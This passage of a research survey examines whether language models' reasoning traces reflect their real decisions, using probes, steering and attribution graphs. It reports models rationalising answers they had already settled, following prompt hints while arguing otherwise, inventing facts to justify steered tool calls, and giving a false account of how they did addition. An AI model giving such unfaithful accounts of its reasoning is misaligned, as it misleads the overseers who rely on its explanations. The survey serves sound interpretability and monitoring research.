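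The probe was not trained on GPQA and was less accurate on it, which could explain some of the difference between the two sets of questions. But forced answers, which don't depend on a probe, show the same pattern. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 also fit the pattern. For the smallest, the probe started near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace, presumably because questions that are easy for a large model are hard for this one.

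In one example, a question about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident before the reasoning began. The model then went through all four options three times in its reasoning, and the probe's confidence did not change. If the model later claimed to have weighed all four, it would be describing its text correctly, but the weighing probably made no difference to its answer.

The gap between probe and monitor shows that the text had not yet revealed the answer, but not that the text was useless. The researchers told the monitor not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, so it was bound to lag behind the probe whenever the model could answer at once.

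Stopping the traces early gives better evidence. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy, so most of the skipped text had done little to improve the answers.

### Backtracking and changes in confidence

Traces often contain phrases such as "wait, that's wrong". If these were just a stylistic habit, they should be equally common whether or not the probe is confident. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They then selected the MMLU responses in which the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's answer stayed at or above 90% throughout.

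The probe was confident throughout in 215 of the 522 responses. These had 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Changes of course were therefore about twice as common in the other responses. The paper's abstract states that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, which is much too strong. The comparison group also included any response in which the probe stayed unsure, without a large shift. Harder questions could explain the difference, since they may both lower the probe's confidence and make the model backtrack more.

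The evidence is even weaker that shifts in the probe coincide with reconsiderations in the text step by step. The researchers counted a 20% change in the probe's top probability between consecutive steps as a shift, and checked whether a reconsideration followed within ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift on MMLU, but not on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, they followed 59% of shifts on MMLU, compared with 35% of windows without a shift, but the pattern reversed on GPQA. Other thresholds and window lengths gave quite different results. A "wait" in a trace is therefore poor evidence that the model's choice changed at that moment.

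The text and the probe's prediction sometimes change together. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a print statement would output in Python 3, it first leaned towards the answer for Python 2. The probe's confidence in that answer had reached 90% before the difference between the versions came up in the trace at step 38. The text and the probe's prediction then both moved to another answer. To a tester who stopped reading at step 37, the choice would have looked settled.

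### Tool choices decodable before the trace

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether models choose to call a tool before they start reasoning or during it. They tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the first reasoning token, the best linear probes predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.90 in the other. Accuracy dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning trace and was nearly perfect by the end. The early predictions matched the late ones over 80% of the time, so the choice may still have changed in a fair number of cases.

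To test whether this early signal affects the choice, the researchers used *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations during a run. They averaged the activations before reasoning over runs that used a tool (*μ*₊) and over runs that did not (*μ*₋), and then replaced the activations *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *α*(*μ*₊ − *μ*₋)

A positive *α* pushes the model towards using a tool and a negative one pushes it away. At the strongest setting, with 100 requests per figure, these shares of the choices flipped:

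| Model | Requests | Steered away from a tool | Steered towards a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%, but the lowest figure at this strength is 11%.

When steering flipped a model's choice, the reasoning in the trace usually supported the new choice. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music, but under steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the steered responses differed from the normal ones. They agreed on 58 of the When2Call requests in which steering had pushed Qwen3-4B into using a tool, and in 53 of these they judged that the response had invented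 facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. When steering pushed a model away from a tool, the traces more often became long and hesitant or wavered between the two actions.

Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote, so the steering may have changed the reasoning, which then changed the choice. In that case, these traces would not be excuses for a choice made elsewhere, although they look like it. Qwen3-4B's results give this explanation some support. The strongest steering flipped 26% to 62% of its choices with reasoning on, compared with 18% to 29% with reasoning off. This difference suggests that the trace affected the choice, although the longer run also gave the steering more tokens to act on.

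### Early answers that the model can still revise

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran similar experiments on five small models that reason when asked but are not specially trained to. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism. The researchers trained probes on activations at the last token before the reasoning. Separately, they replaced the reasoning in 50 correct responses for each model and task, either with an ellipsis or with a slightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

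| Task | AUC before the trace | Answer changed with no trace | Answer changed with a misleading trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The anachronism results are the most useful for judging claims about alternatives. Probes could predict the answers almost perfectly before the reasoning trace, and the models could usually reach them without it, but a misleading trace changed most of them. A model can therefore have a real default answer before it starts reasoning and still abandon it if the reasoning supports a different one.

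Steering along the probe's direction also flipped answers, always more often than steering by the same amount in a random direction. In some of the resulting traces, the model invented a fact to fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. In others, the model stated the right facts and then drew the opposite conclusion. In one of these, it wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

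Cox and colleagues argue that in cases like the limes, the answer bypasses the written reasoning. But they acknowledge that the steering may simply have made the word for one answer more likely, because they steered every token after the prompt, including the answer itself.

In GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model the researchers tried, the probes were weaker on most tasks, and steering had a negligible effect even on anachronisms, where the AUC still exceeded 0.9. The researchers suggest that reasoning models do more of their computation in the reasoning trace. Steering did change the tool choices of two other reasoning models, so the difference may depend on the model, the task or the method.

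### Detecting motivated reasoning

A model may also argue for an answer because of a hint in the prompt. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) call this *motivated reasoning* in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without hints. They called a run motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer, aligned if it would have given that answer anyway, and resistant if it kept its own answer. For two of the three kinds of hint, they excluded traces containing words such as "hint" or "expert", so that the probes could not succeed just by detecting an open admission.

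Their probes, when applied before the trace, separated motivated runs from all others with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.82. On the narrower task of telling motivated runs from aligned ones, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano reading the finished trace. Probes applied at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano, though only slightly for Llama. GPT-5-nano is a small model, so a stronger model reading the trace might have matched these later probes.

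Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had favoured. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 99% at the start of the trace, near the chance level of 25% in the middle, and 95% at the end. A tester who checked only the middle would have concluded that the hint was no longer part of the computation.

The study did not test whether the signals these probes detect cause the model to follow the hint. Models are probably more likely to follow a hint when they cannot answer the question themselves, so a probe might detect that uncertainty rather than a plan to rationalise.

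### Other explanations for an early decodable answer

Before the model writes anything, its activations depend only on the prompt. If a tester sends the coding assistant the same request 100 times, a probe reading those activations will make the same prediction each time, even if 60 runs end with a sorted list and 40 with a hash map. The probe can measure how strongly the prompt favours an answer, but it cannot detect a decision made in a single run.

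An obvious request also makes the outcome predictable from the prompt alone, because a request with no suitable tool will rarely end in a tool call. Probes should therefore be compared with a second predictor that sees only the prompt and is allowed to work out the answer. Neither Esakkiraja and colleagues nor Cox and colleagues report this comparison, and the monitor in *Reasoning Theater* had instructions not to solve the question. Mirtaheri and Belkin did compare their early probes with a text reader, but it read the whole trace rather than only the prompt.

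Studies that predict whether a model will be correct show how much controlling for question difficulty can matter. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that activations before the response carry information about difficulty beyond what the question's length and vocabulary reveal. Bulut notes that few such studies control for difficulty. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), leaving difficulty out of the baseline roughly tripled the probe's apparent benefit, and a model trained to read the visible text predicted about as well as the probe across questions. Difficulty is a bigger concern for probes that predict tool use or motivated reasoning than for probes that predict a specific answer, because difficulty alone doesn't indicate whether the answer will be A or C.

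Boppana and colleagues also trained a probe on random labels to show that their original probe was not computing the answers itself. The random-label probe scored 28%. This is weak evidence, because random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions. Their forced answers are better evidence because the model itself produces the early answer.

Another possibility is that a probe detects a word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles that have several candidate answers. At points where Qwen3.5-4B was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one, one probe correctly predicted the next candidate in 97% of cases. Another probe predicted the final answer in only 22%, close to the 19% expected by chance. The final answer became easy to decode only just before the model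 wrote it, with accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens before to 86% one token before.

Han and colleagues found the opposite when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with an attention probe. The final answer was much easier to decode than the next option named, and the probe could decode it even before the trace had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it was not simply solving the question. The answers decoded early in *Reasoning Theater* are therefore probably not just upcoming words. The reason for the reversal is unclear, since the model, task and probe all changed between the two experiments. Probing for both the next option named and the final answer would be a sensible control, but none of the four earlier studies did this.

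Even a real preference may not last. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) recommends checking whether the model itself would give the decoded answer at that point, whether it would still give it later, and what happens when researchers intervene. The probes that Scalena and colleagues trained to recognise commitment partly build in these checks, because their training labels separate final answers from intermediate guesses. The probes still signalled commitment too early in 2% to 16% of traces on the kind of mathematics problem used in training, and in up to 21% on other tasks.

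Jo found a possible example of late revision in the car wash question. Just before Qwen3-8B wrote its recommendation, a tool that translates activations into words gave "walk" in five of six runs that ended with "drive". The model may have switched its answer at the last moment, or the tool may have been wrong, and six runs are too few to tell which.

Steering with a large push may put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. The natural baseline is a push of equal size in an irrelevant direction, and both steering studies ran a version of it. In the tool-choice study, a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no choices. In the experiments by Cox and colleagues, random directions flipped up to about half of the answers, which is about what guessing would produce. A judge model classified 200 flipped responses and found that 108 both contained a false statement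 and drew a conclusion that did not follow from it, so many of the steered models were reasoning badly in general. Neither study steered only before the trace and then stopped, which would be necessary to show that an early decision carries through to the end.

### Applying this to the hash map

To use a probe on the coding assistant, the tester would need many runs on varied storage requests, labelled by the data structure the assistant chose. Labelling was much easier in these studies because their questions came with a fixed set of answers. The tester would then apply the probe along the trace of the run that produced the claim.

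Suppose the probe gives a sorted list a probability of 97% before the first reasoning token and never drops below 90%. Forced answers agree, and nearly all reruns end with a sorted list. This early commitment counts against the claim that the assistant considered a hash map before choosing, especially if the claim refers to a comparison in the trace, but it does not refute it. The assistant may have compared the two while processing the prompt, or it may have started with a sorted list and used the trace to check that choice. The tester can test the second possibility by editing the comparison to favour a hash map and letting the assistant continue. If the assistant then switches, its early preference could still change.

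Suppose the probability of a sorted list stays near 50% until the assistant compares memory use in its trace, then rises to 95%. The choice was probably still open when the comparison began, so the claim could be true. But the probe's forecast, like a count of reruns, shows only how the run might end, not which options the assistant considered. To find out whether the assistant represented the hash map as an option, we would need a probe trained on options that models did not choose.

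## Looking for the rejected option in the activations

A probe for an option the model rejected is much harder to build than a probe for its final answer. Researchers can label each run with the answer it produced, but they have no record of in which runs the model silently considered a hash map. They could train the probe on runs whose raw traces discuss a hash map, but it might then detect only that the model has just written those words or is about to. Researchers have therefore mostly used artificial tasks with known alternatives, and checked whether the activations carry information about the ones the model did not choose.

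### How a probe can succeed for the wrong reason

A probe for the rejected option may detect only that the prompt mentions it. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, where they tested whether models represent a word well before writing it. If the word was already in the prompt, they recorded the result as "can't say".

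A probe can also infer the rejected option from the chosen one (*reconstruction by elimination*). If the only options are a sorted list and a hash map, activations that reveal the choice of a sorted list also reveal that the hash map was rejected. The probe would then be right every time, even if the model had never represented the hash map as an option.

Having more options weakens this shortcut but does not remove it. Han and colleagues trained a probe to predict which wrong candidate a model was about to name. With *K* candidates, a random guess is right 1/*K* of the time, but a probe that has learned only to avoid the correct answer is right 1/(*K* − 1) of the time. With five candidates, that is 25% instead of 20%. They therefore compared their probe's accuracy with 1/(*K* − 1).

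Some controls are too easy to pass. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) checks that a choice cannot be read from the activations before the first layer, at the token just before the answer. Attention has not yet brought in anything from the rest of the prompt at that point, so even a choice that is obvious from the prompt would pass this check. A second predictor given the whole prompt is a better control, as it is with probes for the final answer.

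### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible enough probe can learn almost any labelling, so high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, fixed wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. A probe can do well on this *control task* only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

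| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes identify parts of speech equally well, but the one with the large hidden layer provides the weakest evidence about ELMo because it does almost as well on meaningless labels.

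*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are too unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control label never changes, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. The objection matters here because a probe for rejected options has more important shortcuts available than memorising words, and a good control should target those.

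In a reasoning trace, a probe can use position in the text as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by shuffling the labels among activations from the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only how common each label is at each position. All 50 probes trained on the real labels beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other. A tester could adapt this to the coding assistant by shuffling the labels among runs of the same request, so that the control probe learns only which requests tend to bring up hash maps.

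### Information the model carries but does not use

A selective probe can still detect information that doesn't affect the model's choice. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as whether the subject was singular, with models trained on tasks that didn't require it. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

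*Amnesic Probing* (2020) recommends removing the information from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. But removing only that information is difficult. In two of the three cases in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), an older removal method damaged the model's main task less than random removals did. Newer, more precise methods avoided this problem.

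Steering can also test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, but a failure is hard to interpret. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), steering along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength, but replacing the activations for one item with those for another changed the model's behaviour. If steering towards "hash map" has no effect on the coding assistant, the probe may have found the wrong direction.

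Even a successful intervention may provide little evidence about the rejected option. In one of Nainani and colleagues' coding tasks, Gemma-2-2B wrote a formula for tetrahedral numbers, *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. Components of its activations favoured the "2" before the model began writing the formula. When the researchers suppressed those components, the model instead wrote a recursive function, which failed the tests. This is good evidence that the model was planning the formula, but not that it had considered recursion. The model may have turned to recursion only because the formula was no longer available.

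Models may also differ in how much they plan. Earlier work found two candidate rhymes active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it wrote a line of verse, but Nainani and colleagues found no such planning in Gemma-2-2B on the same task.

### Predicting the answers a run could still reach

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* whether activations predict the range of answers that forking paths analysis finds by rerunning a model. They trained a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B as it solved ten algebra problems. For comparison, they ran the same text through another model, Gemma 2 2B, and trained a probe on those activations. If the text alone determined how predictable the outcomes were, the two probes should have done about equally well.

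The Llama probe had an error of 0.11, compared with 0.19 for the Gemma probe and 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. The error is a KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Most of the predictable information was therefore available from the text, but Llama's own activations seem to have added some.

This is suggestive evidence from a very small sample. Gemma 2 2B is also the smaller model, so it may just have understood the text less well. The researchers tested the probes on held-out tokens rather than held-out problems, so the probes may have learned how particular responses unfold.

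Zur and colleagues also tried steering on four questions. In one, the model had to calculate the profit or loss on a book. It settled on the wrong answer, a 3% loss, when it wrote "loss" at token 114. Steering towards the correct answer, a 3% profit, was fairly successful before that token and almost never worked after it.

Across the tokens of that response, the success of steering towards the correct answer correlated with that answer's probability in ordinary reruns (0.57, with both on logarithmic scales). The correlation averaged 0.64 over the four questions. Zur and colleagues conclude that models are easiest to steer when they are uncertain. The correlation more directly shows that steering towards an answer works better when that answer is already fairly likely. This at least suggests that steering could help to show whether an option the model claims to have rejected was still available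 at a given point.

But such a forecast, like a count of reruns, does not show which options the model represented. A probe could correctly predict that 40% of the coding assistant's reruns will end with a hash map just by detecting the model's uncertainty about how much memory the device has.

### Evidence that models represent two options at once

The clearest early example comes from grammar. In "After the politician signed the bill", the words "the bill" may be what the politician signed, or they may begin a new clause, as in "After the politician signed the bill was popular". Linguists call sentences like the second one *garden-path sentences* because readers often follow one reading until a later word rules it out.

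Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied such sentences in Pythia-70m, a very small model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many components called *features*, most of which are inactive at any one time. On ambiguous sentences, more than half of the relevant features for each reading were active on average. When they turned up the features for the less likely reading and turned down those for the other, the model's preference reversed. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

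This experiment provides evidence that the model represented two alternatives and used those representations, but it does not show that the model compared them. Hanna and Mueller distinguish representing an ambiguity from recognising it, and a model could give some weight to each reading without recognising the ambiguity. They also asked a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, comprehension questions about the sentences, and found that its answers barely depended on the features that had determined its original reading. A model may therefore represent an alternative but make little use of that representation when answering later questions about the sentence.

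In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in planning. They trained small models to find a path between two points in a network. Each network had two correct paths and one decoy. They call a model *branch-aware* if it keeps several possible continuations available before committing to one.

To measure this, they compressed the model's activations on the prompt into a code *H*, and each path into a code *P*. They then calculated the mutual information between the two codes:

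*I*(*H*; *P*) = Σₕ,ₚ *p*(*h*, *p*) log [*p*(*h*, *p*) / (*p*(*h*) *p*(*p*))]

Mutual information is zero if knowing one code gives no information about the other. When paths were short, the activations of models trained in the usual way had 7.60 times as much mutual information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. When paths were longer, the ratio fell to 1.45, and accuracy fell from 92% to 60%.

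The decoy makes this better evidence than just finding the unused path in the activations. But a model could mark every point that leads to the goal without comparing complete routes. The method also gives only averages over many networks, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cannot tell whether a model represented the other path in any one run, which is what someone would need to know to check a single claim about a hash map.

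In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) followed two competing answers through the reasoning of much larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. In one prompt, they stated that George Auriol worked in London (the correct answer was Paris) and then asked where he worked. At many points in the reasoning, they used a tool to turn the model's activations into text and checked whether either answer appeared in it. They scored each response by how often the true answer appeared minus how often the false one did.

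Gemma's median score was 0.45 without a false statement and −0.35 with one. When the prompt mentioned the wrong answer only in a neutral sentence, such as "Ankara is a city", the score was 0.34. Merely mentioning the wrong answer therefore explains only a small part of the change.

The researchers then strengthened the answer that the model had not chosen. Depending on the model and task, this moved the final scores towards that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, against 50% expected by chance. A case counted as a success even if the final answer stayed the same. The result is decent evidence that the rejected answer can influence the choice when amplified, but weaker evidence that it did so in the original run. The traces could also discuss both answers openly, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave comparing the activations with the written reasoning to future work. Their method may therefore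 reveal little that reading the trace would not.

### Sion's test of the path not taken

Sion separates the claim that a model represented an alternative (*content*) from the claims that it processed the alternative (*processing*) and was guided by it (*guidance*). The experiments test only for content, meaning whether the activations carry information about the option the model rejected.

Gemma 4 31B read a description of a small network with rewards at the ends of its paths, and chose one of two first steps. Sion recorded the activations just before the answer and trained a probe to pick, from six candidates, the second point on the path the model did not choose. The original plan was to predict the last point on that path, but in all 300 pilot networks that point had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a program could have found it without following any path.

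The two networks in each pair had the same best choice but differed on the other path. The probe succeeded on a pair only if it was right about both networks, which independent guessing would achieve for 1/36 of pairs (about 0.028). Sion fixed the probe and the standard for success in advance and ran the test once, on 293 pairs.

The probe scored 0.020. A simple predictor that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, scored 0.195. The test clearly failed, and the predictor's score shows that even the revised target was partly predictable from the text.

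Sion then explored why. The probe could not reliably identify even points that the prompt directly linked to the chosen step, because it represented each candidate by its name without any context. Sion replaced these representations with activations from the places where the model had read the names in the prompt. This raised the score for pairs to 0.688 on development data.

The probe scored 0.688, which would have looked like a success without a control for elimination. The task had only two points at the relevant stage, one on each path, so the control predicted the point on the chosen path and picked the other one. It scored 0.818. The probe's score was therefore no evidence that the activations carried separate information about the rejected path.

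### The paired-world design

Sion redesigned the task so that elimination could not work. The rejected path now split into two branches, P and Q. In one network, P led to a reward and Q to a dead end, and in the paired network, Q led to the reward and P to the dead end.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's first step | Left | Left |
| Branch that leads to the reward | P | Q |
| Branch that leads to a dead end | Q | P |
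| Activations that stand for P and Q | Same | Same |

The activations for P and Q were identical because the model read both names before it reached the rules that differed, and later text cannot affect activations at earlier tokens.

Consider a decoder that sees only the model's choice, the two candidates and their activations. All of these are the same in both worlds, so it must give the same answer in both. The correct answers differ, so it can be right in only one of the two. Random guessing does not help. If the decoder answers P with probability *q* in both worlds, its expected accuracy is

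½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½

Accuracy reliably above 0.5 would therefore have to come from information that changes between the worlds, such as the activations just before the answer. This would support a claim about content, but it would not show that the model had explored the rejected path step by step, because the model could have worked backwards from the reward.

The design also changes how often a decoder would succeed by chance. Sion first planned to count a pair as correct only if the probe was right in both worlds, and assumed that guessing would achieve this 25% of the time. But a decoder that tends to give opposite answers in the two worlds will be right in both about half the time, even if it assigns those answers to the worlds at random. Every simulation of such a decoder counted as a discovery under the planned rule. Before collecting the activations, Sion switched to measuring accuracy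 in each world separately.

The first run was inconclusive because the probe identified the first point on the chosen path only 39.9% of the time, below the required 80%. With more data and a different layer, its accuracy rose to 88.6%. The improved probe also identified which branch continued the chosen path 75.6% of the time.

The probe did not detect the rejected continuation. Its accuracy was 0.521, with a 95% interval from 0.480 to 0.557 (*p* = 0.18).

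### Why the null result does not show absence

The interval does not rule out a small effect. Sion estimated that a new test with 600 families of related networks would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an advantage as small as the one observed. The checks on the chosen path show that the probe could detect some relevant information, but the model may represent a rejected path differently.

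Where the activations are measured also matters. Just before answering, Gemma needed to represent only which first step was better. It could have used the rejected path earlier and stopped representing the names of that path's branches by the point Sion measured.

The probe's accuracy also depended on the arrangement of the prompt. When the rules that differed came before the names of the branches, its accuracy was 0.703. The activations for P and Q could then differ between the worlds, so the limit of 0.5 no longer applied. A decoder that used only those activations scored 0.445, so the successful probe seems to have combined them with the activations just before the answer. Sion chose this comparison after seeing the data, so another experiment would be needed to confirm the result.

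To check their probe's sensitivity, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the final answer to a model's activations. The probe could still detect the signal at a tenth of full strength. This makes a null result more informative, but only about signals of that form. In another of their experiments, a probe failed to train reliably, and they rightly did not treat this as evidence that the information was absent.

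### A checklist for probing the hash map claim

1. **Define the option.** Include requests that mention a hash map in another role, such as existing code that the assistant must not change. Otherwise the probe may detect the topic instead of a possible choice.
2. **Measure early enough.** Record activations before the choice and before the trace names a hash map, at several tokens and layers.
3. **Prevent elimination.** Use more than two options, and compare the probe with a predictor that knows only the choice. A stronger design pairs requests that both lead to a sorted list but have different runners-up, such as a hash map in one and a database in the other. Reruns can help to identify the runner-up.
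4. **Test what the text reveals.** Give a capable language model the prompt, the trace so far and the final choice, and let it predict the rejected option. The probe should do better.
5. **Train control probes.** Shuffle the labels among runs of the same request at the same point in the trace, and report how far the real probe beats the shuffled one.
6. **Check sensitivity.** Make sure the probe can detect the chosen option and a planted signal before interpreting a failure to find the hash map.
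7. **Fix the test in advance.** Use new requests, not just new runs of the old ones, and simulate how often a probe with no relevant information would pass.
8. **Test whether the model uses the information.** Remove or replace it and rerun the model, with a random change of the same size for comparison.
9. **Limit the conclusion.** A successful probe supports only the claim that the model represented a hash map as an option, not that it evaluated the hash map or rejected it because memory was tight.

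## Translating activations into words and altering them

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect, so they have to name a rejected option before they can look for it. Several newer methods turn activations into words without training for any particular option, so they could reveal an alternative that the model left out of its explanation. Researchers can then weaken a concept they find, or swap it for another, and see what the model does. So far, these methods have been much better at showing that a model represents an option than at showing that it evaluated one.

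### Two candidate rhymes

The clearest case of a model representing a real alternative comes from poetry. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised most of this line and looked for a rhyme only at the end. To find out, the researchers traced the computation:

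1. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate the parts of the model that process each token separately. Many of its 30 million features stand for something recognisable, such as a word or a rhyme sound.
2. They ran this network on the couplet, copied the original model's attention patterns, and added correction terms wherever the imitation was inexact.
3. They worked backwards from "rabbit" to calculate how much each active feature had contributed to it, directly or through other features.
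4. They dropped features with little influence and grouped the rest by meaning. The resulting diagram is called an *attribution graph*.
5. They changed the same features in the original model to see whether its output responded as the graph predicted.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the readable network, not Claude itself. The researchers estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are the successes.

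In the graph for the couplet, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. When they tried a similar intervention at each token of the couplet, it worked only at the line break.

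This is good evidence that "habit" was a real candidate. The word was in neither the prompt nor the answer, so its features did not just reflect text that was already there. But the sound of "grab it" activated both words, and the model may have chosen "rabbit" because it also goes with "carrot", without comparing the lines the two words would lead to. The model may also have found "habit" anew once "rabbit" was suppressed, just as Gemma-2-2B turned to recursion when its formula was no longer available. A more direct test would suppress "habit" alone and see whether the model's preference for "rabbit" changes.

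Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the method misses many planned words or the model often doesn't plan.

### A wrong account of addition

In the same study, Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95, and the attribution graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated that the total was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ended in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

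The explanation was partly right, since the model did combine 6 and 9. But the model also claimed to carry the 1, and the graph showed a rough estimate of the total instead. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn to add and learn to explain addition through different processes, and that they learn the explanations by imitating those in their training data. One sum can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a model can give the standard method for a task it performed in another way. "Memory was tight" is also a standard reason for rejecting a hash map, so a model could give that reason even if it wasn't the actual one.

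### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a strict standard for planning, which they first proposed in an earlier version, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*. By this standard, a model plans a word only if it has a representation that causes it to write a context that suits the word and then the word itself. They tested Qwen3 models of five sizes. When the 14-billion-parameter model completed "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" helped it choose "an" over "a". Suppressing such features made correct uses of "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold fixed many errors.

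Couplets gave a different result. Altering the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words they wrote before it made that rhyme no easier to reach than the original words had, so the models had prepared the rhyme sound but mostly not the line leading up to it.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, were more optimistic after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model at a single token near the end of the first line, using the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another. This changed both the rhyme and the words before it. Gemma 2 9B, for example, replaced "where true joy will sing" with "bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues call this kind of planning universal.

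That seems too strong, because their intervention often targeted the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there may change the model's record of the sound it has to match, which it can use when it reaches the end of its own line. A new rhyme is therefore weak evidence of a plan. Changes to the words before the rhyme are better evidence, but a model might prepare only a short final phrase. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of this in larger models, which sometimes set up endings such as "in the night".

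Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether other models use the information at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models tested, a probe could decode the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completed lines switched to the other poem's rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, hardly any did, although the same replacement at the rhyming word had a large effect. Of all the models tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. The experiment used just five pairs of poems, so the 63% is imprecise (95% interval 48% to 78%), but the contrast between models is clear.

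Small models may not plan at the line break. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, first reported replicating the Claude result in two small models. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin explained that the intervention had worked only at the last token before the rhyme, where it could change the next word directly. In a follow-up on four small models, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), replacing the activations at the line break in every layer changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at baseline. Jacopin thinks this limits where the Claude finding applies but doesn't refute it.

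These follow-ups mostly test whether a model prepares its rhyme, not whether it considers several candidates. Most of the evidence for two competing words still comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### The Jacobian lens

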